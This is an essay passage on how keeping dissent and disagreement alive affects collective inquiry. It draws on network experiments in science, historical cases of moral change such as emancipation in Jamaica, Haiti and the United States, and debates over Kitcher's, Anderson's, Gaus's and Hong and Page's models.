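In his recent survey, Zollman makes the more careful claim that diverse search helps when a problem is difficult. A bandit problem is difficult if the options are about equally good or if chance makes their results vary a lot. A landscape is difficult if it is rugged, because someone who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low peak. If a problem is easy, people will probably solve it on their own.

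### What it costs to keep people disagreeing

Besides delaying agreement, some ways of keeping people's opinions diverse are impractical or unfair, even though they work in simulations.

Limiting communication is hard to organise, since scientists want to publish and their colleagues want to read what they find. Somebody must also know in advance that the question is hard, because on an easy question the only effect is delay. And if communication falls too far, the community may split into camps that never agree. Keeping people apart briefly is more practical. Four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project each made an image of a black hole without consulting the others before comparing results, which stopped one team's mistakes from spreading to the rest. But the teams were using different methods to check one result, not pursuing a rival theory.

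Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor simulated inquirers who tended to ignore evidence against what they already believed. Groups with a mild form of this bias did better than groups without it, but a strong form divided groups into lasting camps. Nobody knows how to give real scientists the mild form without the strong one. Scientists who keep rejecting a well-supported conclusion can also damage public trust in it.

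Prejudice can prolong disagreement too. Jingyi Wu modelled a community in which a dominant group ignored the results of a marginalised group, while the marginalised group learned from everybody. The dominant group had less evidence, so its members kept trying different options for longer. The marginalised group learned from those trials and reached the truth more often than it would have without the prejudice, whereas the dominant group reached it less often. This gives the dominant group a reason to start listening to the marginalised group. It doesn't justify keeping the prejudice, which wrongs the people it excludes and may also deny them credit for being right.

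Paying people to explore has fewer drawbacks. Zollman points out that exploration is a public good, so inquirers tend to leave too much of it to one another. A funding body can reserve some of its money for less promising projects, or hold a lottery among proposals that meet a minimum standard. Everyone still sees all the results, so news of a success spreads quickly. But the scientists who take on these projects risk spending years without a discovery, and it would be fair to compensate them for that.

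In medicine, the ethics of trials limits even this. A doctor should not give a patient a treatment she believes is worse just to keep it in use. If doctors really disagree, a funder can support each in testing the treatment she prefers. If almost no doctor favours a treatment, there may be no ethical way to continue testing it on patients.

### Experiments with people

Real people may not behave like simulated inquirers, so several researchers have put volunteers into groups and controlled whose work each person could see. As Zollman notes, these experiments mostly use problems like the landscapes, in which people search among many possible solutions. They therefore test the general idea better than they test his model of two treatments with noisy results.

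In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and receive scores, which their neighbours in the network could also see. People tended to settle on similar guesses even when a different guess would have scored just as well. Groups made up of local cliques did better on the harder problems, which called for broad exploration, while groups with more long-distance links did better on problems that called for less. This supports limiting communication, but only on the harder problems.

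Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite on a problem that was meant to be hard. They ran 256 web-based experiments, using eight different networks, in which groups of 16 searched for the highest point on a landscape with one main peak and many smaller bumps. Groups did better when their network spread information quickly. Zollman's survey cites this study among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, but its main finding counts against that. Smaldino and colleagues suggest that people did not all do the same thing even when they could see what everyone else was doing, so the groups did not need a sparse network to keep their solutions diverse.

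The clearest support for limiting communication comes from Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They recruited 180 data scientists for eight trials. In each trial, two groups of ten (twenty in the last trial) worked on the same prediction problem from the same starting points. In one problem, participants chose which of 14 variables to use in forecasting a company's sales, which allowed 2^14, or 16,384, different models. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy another participant's entire model. Members of one group saw the four best models in their whole group, while members of the other saw only the models of their four nearest neighbours in a ring.

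After the first round, the groups that saw everything were ahead, with average solutions 69% better than those of the other groups. Most of their members (64%) had immediately copied the best model available. But then they got stuck, and by the end the groups with limited communication had the better solution in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, the chance of one kind of group winning all eight would be 2/256, or about 0.8%. The groups with limited communication found the best possible model in four trials, and the others never found it. Both kinds of group put equal effort into exploring, but the groups with limited communication tried 36% more distinct models because their members started each round in different places.

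Brackbill and Centola designed the task to match the theory closely. If a change made a participant's model worse, the software restored her previous model, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to reach a better model later. Participants also couldn't copy just one part of a colleague's model. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people can only make small improvements or copy a whole solution, though many real problems give them more freedom.

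In *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019) gave people a problem they could solve only by abandoning a wrong answer. They recruited 1,620 people and put them in groups of nine to solve a murder mystery in fifteen minutes. The early clues pointed to an innocent suspect. After five minutes, new clues made it possible to identify the real culprit, and after ten minutes a message ruled the innocent suspect out.

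In the most successful groups, one person in the middle exchanged messages with the other eight, who could not contact one another. On average, 4.7 of the nine finished with the right answer. In groups where everybody could contact everybody, the average was 3.5, but these groups tended to finish with nearly everyone right or nearly everyone wrong, and in at least half of them no more than one person was right. The difference between the averages was not statistically significant by the usual standard, although groups with one person in the middle were clearly less likely to do very badly.

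Having few links was not enough. Groups of three loosely connected cliques averaged 3.2, about the same as people who received no messages. Shore and colleagues also tested networks with a small central circle instead of one central person. When the circle mostly sent messages to the others, the average was 3.1, and when it mostly received messages from them, the average was 4.0. The people at the edge were useful because they reached their own conclusions, but others could benefit only if someone in the middle heard those conclusions.

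In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) used a simulation to explain why such findings conflict. Their 16 problem solvers searched a landscape with many peaks, and each had a skill that revealed some solutions her colleagues could not see. When a solver copied, she moved to her most successful neighbour's solution. When she collaborated, she kept working on her own solution, and her neighbours used their skills to show her improvements to it.

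Problem solvers who only copied did better in a line, where each could see only the people next to her, while those who only collaborated did better when everyone was in contact. Copying raised the average member's score, but the best solution in a group that only copied was worse than the best one found by the same number of people working alone. Groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. With at least one round of collaboration, they did better when everyone was in contact.

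This fits Brackbill and Centola's result, since their participants could take a colleague's model only as a whole. It is less clear that it explains Mason and Watts's result, because seeing other people's guesses and choosing to look elsewhere is not quite collaboration in this sense. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) had already shown in simulations that either kind of network can perform better, depending on how people learn from one another. Both explanations imply that the right amount of communication depends on how people use what they hear.

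### When early agreement is dangerous

A community has more reason to worry about agreeing too early if the question has these features:

- Chance can easily hide which option is better, because the options work about equally well or their results vary a great deal.
- Little evidence is available for each decision, because few people are investigating or they make up their minds after a few cases.
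- People learn about an option only while somebody is using it.
- The best answer differs from the accepted one in several ways at once, so changing one thing at a time makes matters worse.
- The community will live with its answer for a long time and can afford to wait for a better one.

If people keep learning about an option after dropping it, they will eventually find out if dropping it was a mistake, however hard the question is in other ways. If two options are nearly equal, a community can easily choose the wrong one, but it loses little each time it uses that option. In Zollman's example, the wrong choice helps one fewer patient in a thousand. Mistakes are more serious when the options differ a lot on average but chance hides the difference, or when small improvements can't lead to a much better answer.

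The search for the cause of ulcers had some of these features but not others. Antibiotics prevent ulcers from returning far better than antacids do, so a fair trial of modest size would probably have shown the difference. But doctors could not learn this while hardly any of them prescribed antibiotics for ulcers. In 1960, funding a trial of antibiotics would have helped them more than keeping them from reading Palmer.

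## 2014 to 2021: dissent in the history of moral change

Mill thought people could test ideas about how to live by living according to them, much as doctors could have tested antibiotics on ulcers by prescribing them. In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, he writes that as long as people are imperfect, there should be "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions, so that people can learn from practice what each way of life is worth. His one limit was that an experiment should not injure anyone else. Philosophers now usually call these experiments in living.

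### Mill's own experiment

A way of life can be tested only if something could count against it. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) explained what that might be for conceptions of the good, meaning views about what makes a life go well. Her main example was Mill himself. His father brought him up on the doctrines of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in value only by their amount. At twenty, Mill realised that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about, and he was depressed for months. Bentham's theory did not explain the crisis or offer a way out of it. Poetry helped, especially Wordsworth's, and Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

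Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes the test Anderson drew from this. A conception of the good should give a person a self-understanding she finds compelling and explain both her crisis and her recovery. Bentham's conception failed this test in Mill's case.

The evidence is thin because it comes from one man, Mill, judging his own experience. People recover from depression for many reasons, and a loyal Benthamite could say that Mill had just had too little pleasure. Mill's experiment also concerned what was good for him, whereas many moral disputes are about what people owe one another.

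Ryan Muldoon, who had worked with Weisberg on simulations of scientists exploring a landscape, argued in 2015 that larger experiments could address such disputes, because a whole group can try out new rules for living together. Schliesser finds an early example in Robert Owen, who ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland. Owen housed his workers well, educated their children before putting them to work, and made a large profit. He announced that the experiment had proved his principles true for all times and people. But he had designed it himself, taught the villagers his principles from early childhood and published no data, and the workers had little say in whether it had succeeded.

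### What emancipation was supposed to test

Anderson's later work is about experiments in which the people affected did have a say. Most people think the world learned something when it turned against slavery. In her talk *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asked how we could know this without assuming our present beliefs are right. She looked for the answer in how people had changed their minds and in what happened when slavery ended. She developed her answer in two lectures in 2014, an address in 2015 and a chapter in 2016.

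One of the lectures, Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), treats emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a series of experiments with free labour. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would not work, while many white abolitionists expected them to stay on the plantations and work hard for wages. Some abolitionists also feared sudden emancipation. The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, recounts Anderson's example of Nicolas de Condorcet, a French opponent of slavery who wanted to end it gradually. He imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge on their masters, and that the colonies would collapse.

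Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in 1834, but only in name. It required most former slaves to work unpaid as "apprentices" for their old masters, for up to 45 hours a week and up to six years. Antigua skipped the apprenticeship and freed everyone immediately, which King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* calls "a bold measure which met with success". That is evidence against Condorcet's fears, though Antigua was a favourable place to try it because planters owned nearly all the land and freed people could therefore find little other work.

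Jamaica, which had about half of all the slaves under British rule, was a harder test. Griffith-Hughes (2003) argues that planters there tried to keep control by coercion and drove their workers away. According to *The Problems of Apprenticeship*, freed people saw apprenticeship as an attack on their freedom, and their testimony and resistance forced it to end early, in 1838.

Sugar production then fell, as the defenders of slavery had predicted. An article by the historian Pieter Emmer for History in Focus, a website of London's Institute of Historical Research, describes the abolitionists' dismay. Many freed people left the plantations, but they generally became neither independent farmers nor better-paid workers. The abolitionists blamed the planters and the government rather than their own unrealistic hopes.

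According to Tam, Anderson reads the same facts differently. White observers took the fall in output and the shorter working hours as signs that black people could not handle freedom. But freed people were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They wanted to be their own bosses, an ambition that white people admired in one another. Sugar production showed whether freed people would keep doing what their masters had wanted, so it was a poor measure of whether freedom had succeeded.

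Self-interest does not fully explain why the British chose that measure. *Emancipation to Indenture* notes that Parliament had repeatedly acted against the planters' interests, yet the government and the abolitionists deliberately kept the plantation system. Perhaps they found it hard to imagine a prosperous Caribbean without plantations.

In Haiti, people argued about what freedom meant under a black leader. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave, issued a constitution in 1801 that abolished slavery forever but kept the plantations and required labourers to stay on them. Kaisary finds two conceptions of freedom in this period, Louverture's conservative one and a more radical one that came from people's experience of slavery. Louverture needed exports and had an army to pay for, and a supporter of Anderson might add that he now held power over the labourers.

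In the United States, many freed people settled on land that its white owners had fled, but President Andrew Johnson gave it back to the owners. According to Schlager Group's *Sharecropper Contract*, freed people then had to go back to working for white planters, but many refused to work in gangs like those used under slavery. As a compromise, they accepted sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and gave the owner part of the crop. Painter (1990) agrees with economic historians who argue that black workers also became scarcer, because women stopped working for anyone but their families, children went to school, and the people who stayed in the workforce worked less. The shortage pushed wages up.

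Anderson concludes that in all three places, freed people won more freedom at work than many white abolitionists would have granted them on moral arguments alone. They also changed what people understood by free labour. A white abolitionist could regard a man as free if he signed a contract and received wages, even if he still did the same work in the same field under the same overseer. Freed people insisted that freedom included some control over who employed them, how long they worked, and which family members worked at all.

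Some of this was bargaining rather than moral learning. Employers pay more when workers are scarce, whether or not they have come to respect them. Sharecropping also left many families poor and in debt, and Southern states later took the vote away from most black men. Anderson says only that the freed people's efforts partly corrected racist views.

### Why the powerful are hard to persuade

Anderson thinks power explains why white people so often misjudged these questions. "Power makes people morally blind", she writes in the 2016 chapter, which Tam quotes. She argues that people whom nobody can hold to account find it hard to tell what is right from what they want, and that they adjust the facts or the principle to suit themselves without noticing.

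Condorcet is one of Anderson's main examples because he accepted that slavery violated human rights and did not want to defend it. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a conversation with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she pointed out that he wanted women to have equal rights immediately but was willing to make slaves wait decades. She takes this as a sign of bias. He may have feared violence from slaves and not from women, but that would not explain why he thought slaveholders were fit to teach their victims to use freedom responsibly.

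Defenders of slavery also claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be slaves. This is excellent evidence, and it doesn't depend on any moral theory. But people with enough at stake can explain away almost any evidence. In 1851 a Louisiana doctor, Samuel Cartwright, claimed that slaves who ran away were suffering from a mental disease.

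For this reason, Anderson doubts that arguments among powerful people will correct their bias. She thinks correcting it requires what she calls contention, in which people who reject a rule complain about it, demand a change and disrupt its normal operation. Slaves escaped, broke tools and walked off plantations without permission. Civil rights campaigners in the 1950s and 1960s boycotted buses and blocked traffic. Contention forces the powerful to listen by making it hard for them to carry on as usual, and it gives them information they did not have.

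Anderson has another reason for treating resistance as evidence. She believes moral principles are those that everyone could accept, so when people refuse to live under a rule, they provide direct evidence against it. She says that one or two people objecting to slavery doesn't show much, but hundreds of thousands organising against it is very strong evidence.

Tam also describes how black abolitionists corrected white ones. White abolitionists tended to stress the cruelty of slavery and to ask for pity. Black abolitionists said the aim should be equal dignity and full political rights. This is a good example of Mill's claim that each side may hold part of the truth, though here both sides opposed slavery.

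Arguments sometimes persuade people with power. William Henry Brisbane came from a slaveholding family in South Carolina and attacked abolitionists in the Baptist newspaper he edited. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* records that he turned against slavery after trying and failing to refute the Baptist educator Francis Wayland. But debate could also harden views. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes how most Protestants once regarded slavery as a tolerable evil, but as some attacked it more forcefully, others began to defend it as an ideal.

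### Whether the British needed persuading

Anderson also uses the campaign against the British slave trade, from 1787 to 1807. Tam argues that the campaign does not fit Anderson's theory. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, and slaves had no equal part in it. More importantly, Tam thinks the British public already knew that slavery was wrong. Even the trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided the moral question and talked about the economy.

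On Tam's account, Britons put up with the slave trade because of a social norm. They believed that national honour rested on commerce and property, and expected one another to go along with it. The abolitionists succeeded by persuading them that an honourable Briton could not trade in human beings. They spoke as patriots and relied on a 1772 court judgment that many took to mean that English law did not allow slavery. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Brown also looks beyond moral argument, and attributes much of the campaign's timing to circumstances that the American Revolution created.

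If Tam is right, the campaign is weak evidence for a truth-tracking argument. The campaigners would have got people to act on a belief they already held. That is a great achievement, but it does not make anyone's beliefs more accurate.

Anderson has a partial reply. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano published books that helped refute claims about black inferiority, and white campaigners relied on what former slaves told them. Tam accepts this but points out that black abolitionists were a small minority in the movement. Anderson's theory fits the end of slavery better than the end of the slave trade. Tens of thousands of Jamaican slaves rebelled in the winter of 1831 to 1832, and Parliament passed the abolition act in 1833.

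### Kitcher's method

In 1990 Kitcher asked how scientists should divide their labour. In *Moral Progress* (2021) he asks how communities could improve their morals more quickly and with less bloodshed. His three cases are the abolition of slavery, the growth of opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex love.

In *A method for moral progress*, Kitcher (2022) describes moral progress as progress *from* a problem rather than *towards* a goal. He rejects the view that it consists in discovering truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. He distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which the oppressed complain and others ignore them, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed don't complain because they have accepted the prevailing view of themselves.

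For problems of exclusion, Kitcher proposes a procedure. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles, of which the central ones work roughly like this:

1. Somebody resents something that the accepted morality permits.
2. Representatives of the different views in the group being challenged consider the complaint, with good information and some initial sympathy for the people making it. They decide whether it is urgent.
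3. If it is, representatives of everyone affected discuss what to do. They must respect the best available evidence and try to understand one another's position.
4. They adopt a change if everyone in such a discussion would endorse it.
5. The change counts as progress if it would survive an endless series of further discussions of this kind.

Moral inquiry therefore starts with dissent, because there is nothing to discuss until somebody complains. But nobody can check whether a change meets the standard in the fifth step, since nobody can hold endless discussions. A community can know only that the change has survived discussion so far.

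Kellogg quotes a commentator in Kitcher's book who objects that much moral progress has been "a history of power" rather than conversation. Nobody invited the American suffragists to converse, for example. Kellogg reports that Kitcher treats this as a mistake that a better method would correct. That is a fair answer, since Kitcher is recommending a method rather than describing what happened. But the people with power would have to agree to use it, and Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that white Southerners were happy to talk forever as long as nothing changed. Kitcher's method may therefore need some of the contention Anderson describes to get the conversation started.

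### When the wronged do not complain

Neither contention nor conversation starts if the people a rule harms think it is right. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) explains how this can make Kitcher's procedure fail. If women accept that certain lives are not for them, they do not protest, and even sympathetic men may reasonably conclude that nothing is wrong.

Mill had faced this problem in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). His opponents said that women accepted their position. He answered that many did not, and that men had raised women to accept it because a man wanted his wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one". On this view, women's silence was poor evidence that they were content.

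People may also stay silent simply because they fear punishment. In England sex between men was a crime until 1967, so a man who complained about the law from personal experience risked prosecution. Some gay men thought nothing was wrong with them but kept quiet, while others believed they were ill and looked for a cure. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell the two groups apart, though only the second had accepted the prevailing view.

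Kitcher's remedy is for societies to review their restrictions regularly, even if nobody has complained. They would ask which ideals and ways of life they treat as unsuitable for some groups, and estimate how much suffering this would cause if the usual assumptions were wrong. In effect, the reviews would make it somebody's job to dissent on behalf of people who don't object themselves. Kellogg notes that philosophers would help ensure that the reviews happen.

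The reviewers may be the ones who are mistaken. A woman who says she is happy raising children at home may be right, and someone who calls her happiness false consciousness is overruling her about her own life. Kitcher accepts that every society has to limit people somehow, so the reviewers would also have to judge which limits are unfair.

Mill suggested a safer approach, in which a community removes a restriction and sees who takes up the opportunity. He argued that nobody knows what women can do while they have lived only under the arrangements of his time, and that there is no need to forbid them to do what they are unable to do. Women who prefer the old way of life can keep it. This approach works for careers and education, where one person's choice leaves others free to choose differently, but it works less well when the restriction protects somebody else.

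### Dissenters who were wrong

Anderson and Kitcher both learn from cases in which we now think the dissenters were right. Kitcher does this deliberately. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes his advice to "focus only on the heroes" to see what good moral inquiry looks like. This may be a sensible way to find out how dissenters have succeeded, but it has the same limit as Mill's use of Socrates and Jesus, because the cases are chosen with hindsight.

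Francis Galton was a dissenter too. In 1865 he proposed improving the human race by encouraging talented people to marry each other, and he later recalled that the public had not been ready for the idea. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. By the 1920s eugenics was respectable, and American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, many of them against their will. A historian writing in 1925 about brave dissenters who overcame prejudice might have included Galton.

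The same person could be right in one cause and wrong in another. Victoria Woodhull ran for US president in 1872, when women could not vote in most of the country, and in 1891 she published a eugenic pamphlet, *The Rapid Multiplication of the Unfit*. *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a short University of Bath essay on Anderson's lecture about British abolition, warns that social movements can also be reactionary. In California in the 1870s, white labourers who felt wronged by their employers marched and organised against Chinese immigrants, and in 1882 Congress banned Chinese labourers from entering the country.

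Suppose that a small minority rejects the accepted view on each of 1,000 moral questions, and that the minority is right on 50 of them. Suppose also that a minority has a 40% chance of eventually winning if it is right and a 2% chance if it is wrong. Then 39 minorities win, of which 20 are right and 19 are wrong, and the community ends up with one more true belief than it started with. But its members now hold the winners' views, so they will probably regard all 39 victories as progress. A historian who studies only those victories will conclude that successful dissenters are always right.

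To avoid this, a researcher would have to choose the dissenters before knowing what became of them. She might use pamphlets, sermons, petitions and court records from Britain in 1820 to list every moral view that a small minority defended in public. She would then find out whether each view won, including those now forgotten. She would also have to count the harm that mistaken dissenters did. Even then, more records would survive from movements that had money or eventually succeeded, and she would be judging the views by her own beliefs. She could reduce this last problem by also checking the dissenters' factual predictions, such as whether freed slaves would take revenge.

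One can also easily object that Anderson generalises from very few cases. In her 2015 address, *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson says that mass resistance is "needed" to make people at every level of society reason seriously about what to do, and that the oppressed must take part in it. This is too strong, because some moral mistakes have been corrected without the victims' own resistance. Animals and infants cannot organise, yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and many countries later restricted child labour.

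The first part of Anderson's best reply is that she found a similar pattern in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which had different governments and ended slavery in very different ways. These cases are still not independent, since all three were plantation societies in the same part of the world, and people in each knew what had happened in the others.

Second, Anderson compares contention with the blinding of medical trials. Researchers don't tell doctors or patients who is getting the real drug, because people tend to see what they hope to see. A blinded trial can still give a wrong answer, but it deserves more confidence than an unblinded one. She says a moral conclusion likewise deserves more confidence if people reached it in a way that reduces the bias of the powerful. This argument depends mainly on how bias works rather than on the number of cases.

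It also gives Anderson an answer to the selection problem, because she can judge how a moral change came about without first assuming that the result was right. Freed people helped decide what freedom meant. The people American states sterilised had almost no say in eugenic policy, and Chinese workers had little say in the law that excluded them. She can therefore distrust both policies without relying on the fact that most people now condemn them.

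The comparison with medicine has a weakness, however. Researchers can check whether blinding matters by comparing blinded and unblinded trials of the same drug, but nobody can compare the abolition of slavery with and without contention. Her test also requires us to know whom a rule wrongs, and people often disagree about that, as in the abortion debate, where each side says it speaks for someone the other ignores.

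### Mill's claims after abolition

The history strongly supports Mill's claim that sincere and intelligent people can be badly wrong about morality, and that respectable opinion can agree with them for centuries. It also supports his view that people need both experience and discussion to correct their mistakes. In 1830 nobody could settle by argument what freed people would do. After 1838, people knew that sugar production had fallen, but they still had to discuss what this meant. They understood it better if they listened to the people who had stopped cutting the cane, so Mill was right that we should hear an opinion from those who hold it.

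Mill's confidence in free discussion is harder to assess. Anderson argues that decades of debate did little to change slaveholders' minds, but the American South did not allow free debate. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist mail, and several slave states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. From 1836 to 1844, the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Mill could fairly say that the slaveholders had not met his conditions for free discussion. Britain had more open debate and ended slavery about thirty years before the United States did. But Britain had far fewer slaveholders at home, and Tam's account suggests that most Britons had long known what was right without acting on it.

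The history also makes it harder to separate speech from action as Mill did. White people learned much of what they did about slavery because slaves escaped, rebelled or stopped work, and most of this was illegal. Mill hated slavery and would have defended a slave's right to escape. But he limited experiments in living to those that do not injure others, and a slaveholder would have said that every escape injured him. One can reject that complaint only if one already thinks he had no right to own anybody.

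## 2015 to 2026: whether moral questions fit the models

Kitcher and Zollman wrote about molecules, theories and medicines. Applying their models to ethics means assuming that moral questions resemble scientific ones in five ways:

- People who disagree are looking for the same thing.
- They can recognise a better answer when they have one.
- They learn about an option only when somebody tries it.
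- Whoever tries an option bears the cost if it goes badly.
- Inquiry should end in agreement.

The treatment of laying hens is a good case for checking whether moral questions fit the models. A hen in a battery cage has less floor space than the area of a sheet of typing paper. Switzerland got rid of such cages in the early 1990s. Since 2012 the European Union has banned the barest cages but allowed larger ones with perches and nests, and many other countries allow both.

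A trial here means a country changes how its farmers keep hens and sticks with it for some years. The result includes facts, such as how many hens die, how many break bones and what eggs cost. It also includes a verdict, which is what people who know these facts think of the practice. A misleading run would be a few bad years that don't reflect how well the practice works once farmers are used to it. For example, hens kept loose in a barn sometimes peck one another to death, and farmers need time to learn how to prevent this. A country that went back to cages after two years of heavy losses would resemble Zollman's researchers, who dropped the better treatment after an unlucky start.

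| Assumption | Mill | Kitcher | Zollman |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common target | Partly, since each side may have part of the truth | Yes | Yes |
| Recognisable success | People must be able to tell good arguments from bad | Yes, as soon as someone succeeds | Yes, but only after many noisy results |
| Evidence only from trying | No, discussion provides evidence too | Yes, since only work on a theory can establish it | Yes |
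| The inquirer bears the cost | Yes, for experiments in living | Not in the mathematics | Not in the mathematics |
| Agreement as the end | Yes, with some regret | Yes | Yes |

The mathematics is the same no matter whom a failed trial harms, but whether a community may run the trial depends heavily on who would bear that harm.

### A climb that looks different to each climber

Suppose one voter wants hens to suffer less, another thinks people should not keep hens for eggs at all, and a third thinks only human interests count. Their country bans cages, after which hens' broken bones fall by half and egg prices rise by a fifth. The first voter sees a success and the third a failure. The second may think the ban made things worse, because shoppers now buy eggs with a clear conscience. More data about bones and prices will not make the three voters agree.

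Gerald Gaus, an American political philosopher, built such differences into a model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He treated the search for justice as a climb on a rugged landscape, where each position is a possible way of arranging society and its height is how just that arrangement would be. But each person's landscape depends on what Gaus calls her perspective, which includes her standards of justice, her predictions about how different societies would work, and her sense of which societies resemble one another.

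The landscape is rugged because institutions affect one another, so a change that helps in one setting can do harm in another. Gaus (2018), replying to critics of the book, gives the example of a society that scores 50 for justice and whose ideal scores 100. One reform would make the society more like the ideal but lower its score to 40, while another would raise its score to 60 but leave it less like the ideal. He calls this dilemma "The Choice".

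Someone who wants a world without cages could easily face a choice between improving conditions now and moving towards her ideal. If her country bans cages but goes on importing eggs, production may move to places with worse cages, and she might score that outcome at 40. She might score a requirement for larger cages at 60, but farmers who have just paid for them will fight a complete ban for years. Gaus thinks we understand only societies close to our own, so her ideal is partly a guess. If she always moves towards it, she may give up real improvements for a society she would not want once she got there.

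The political scientist Scott Page raises another difficulty in Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018). Suppose a society has to choose institutions for twenty matters. If it can escape a low peak by changing two at once, it has 190 pairs to consider, but if it has to change four, it has 4,845 sets to consider. On a more rugged landscape, a society therefore has to judge larger changes, which it understands less well than small ones.

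Wiens (2017) objects to picturing justice as a landscape, warning that a metaphor that helps people notice some features of a subject can permanently blind them to others. Gaus replies that the landscape has become a formal model with defined terms, much as game theory no longer depends on board games. That answers the charge of vagueness, but it does not show that anyone can measure the heights. *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Barrett 2020) describes a more straightforward approach of finding a particular injustice, working out its causes and proposing a narrow remedy. For example, someone can object to hens' broken bones without having an ideal of how people and hens should live together.

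Gaus values disagreement because a person with one perspective tends to get stuck. A voter weighing cages against barns may never think of breeding hens that peck less, while a geneticist might think of it at once. But the more a perspective differs from ours, the less sense we can make of it. In Gaus's example, an atheist considers an evangelical Christian deranged, and the Christian considers the atheist evil. He hopes ideas can still pass between them through intermediaries, such as a Catholic scientist who talks to the evangelical and a broad-minded secular scientist who talks to the atheist.

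### The Hong and Page theorem

Gaus took the idea that different perspectives help one another from a theorem that Page and the economist Lu Hong published in 2004. Page's slogan for it is "diversity trumps ability".

Several people are looking for the highest point on a landscape, and each climbs by her own method until it finds nothing higher. One of them can get stuck only at A, C or the summit, and another only at B, D or the summit. If these two take turns, each starting where the other got stuck, they will stop only where both get stuck, which is the summit.

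The theorem assumes that no searcher moves to a worse point, that none can reach the summit from every starting point, that from any point below the summit some searcher can find a better one, and that one searcher is best on average. It concludes that a large enough group of searchers drawn at random will outperform an equally large group of the best searchers from a still larger pool.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two points can have the same height, because a searcher can then move without improving anything. She illustrates the proof of the corrected version with a die whose six faces stand for six searchers. A random group chosen by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, since the chance of missing any is less than 0.1%. The fifty best from 10,000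 rolls will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best searcher. By assumption, all six together always reach the summit and the best one alone does not always reach it, so the random group does better.

This is a serious objection. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, and even fifty people with the same training would not be copies of one another.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which searchers looked for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a ring. Each searcher had three step sizes between 1 and 20 and used them repeatedly in a fixed order. Ten searchers chosen at random did better together than the ten best individual searchers. Thompson reproduced this result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than the typical random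 group.

The philosopher Daniel Singer defended the original interpretation in a 2019 article, *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Thompson's published lists also give it some support. Hong and Page's measure counts how often two searchers differ in the same place, so it treats the sequences 10-6-17 and 17-10-6 as completely different, although both repeat the same steps in the same cycle. Both were among Thompson's ten best searchers. Those ten largely duplicated one another, using only 10 of the 20 possible step sizes between them, while her ten random searchers used 19.

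So the simulation illustrates a limited benefit of variety. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that the result depends on how irregular the landscape is, and that the best individuals can do better on smoother landscapes. The theorem adds little to this. Romaniega (2023) renewed the criticism and argued that the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem to defend democracy, had misstated both its content and its assumptions.

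The theorem's most troublesome assumption for ethics is that every searcher agrees on how high each point is. Thompson had no reason to attack it. The three voters don't agree on this, so a reform that gets one of them unstuck may look to another like a step down. Gaus dropped the assumption, which left him with the weaker claim that people with other perspectives can *sometimes* show us an option that is better by our own standards.

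### Who can tell that a trial succeeded

Page calls anything that can score a proposed solution an "oracle." A team writing code nearly has one, because it can run the program, but he concedes that a society choosing its institutions surely does not.

In *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) suggest that people's moral intuitions can partly serve this purpose. Suppose you normally lie when a friend asks about an unflattering dress, but this time you tell her the truth. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes clothes, as you predicted. You have learned no new facts about her, but you may no longer think honesty would be wrong in such cases. Similarly, someone who already knows the figures for broken bones in caged hens might still change her mind about caging them when she visits a shed.

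Popper and Hänni argue that imagining a case is not a full substitute for facing it. In an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, people could let five mice receive an electric shock or redirect it to a single mouse. Those who believed the mice were real were more willing to redirect the shock than those who only imagined the choice. Popper and Hänni admit that such studies are small. They also know of no experiment on whether facing a dilemma once changes how people handle the next one, though their argument depends most on this point.

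Moral evidence can come from arguments as well as real trials, even if trials teach people things that thought cannot. Plutarch argued against eating meat about 1,900 years ago, and a reader today can weigh his arguments without knowing any vegetarians, whereas a doctor learns nothing about an untried drug by reading a defence of it. A moral option that nobody practises is therefore harder to lose for good than a treatment in Zollman's model, as long as somebody still reads the case for it.

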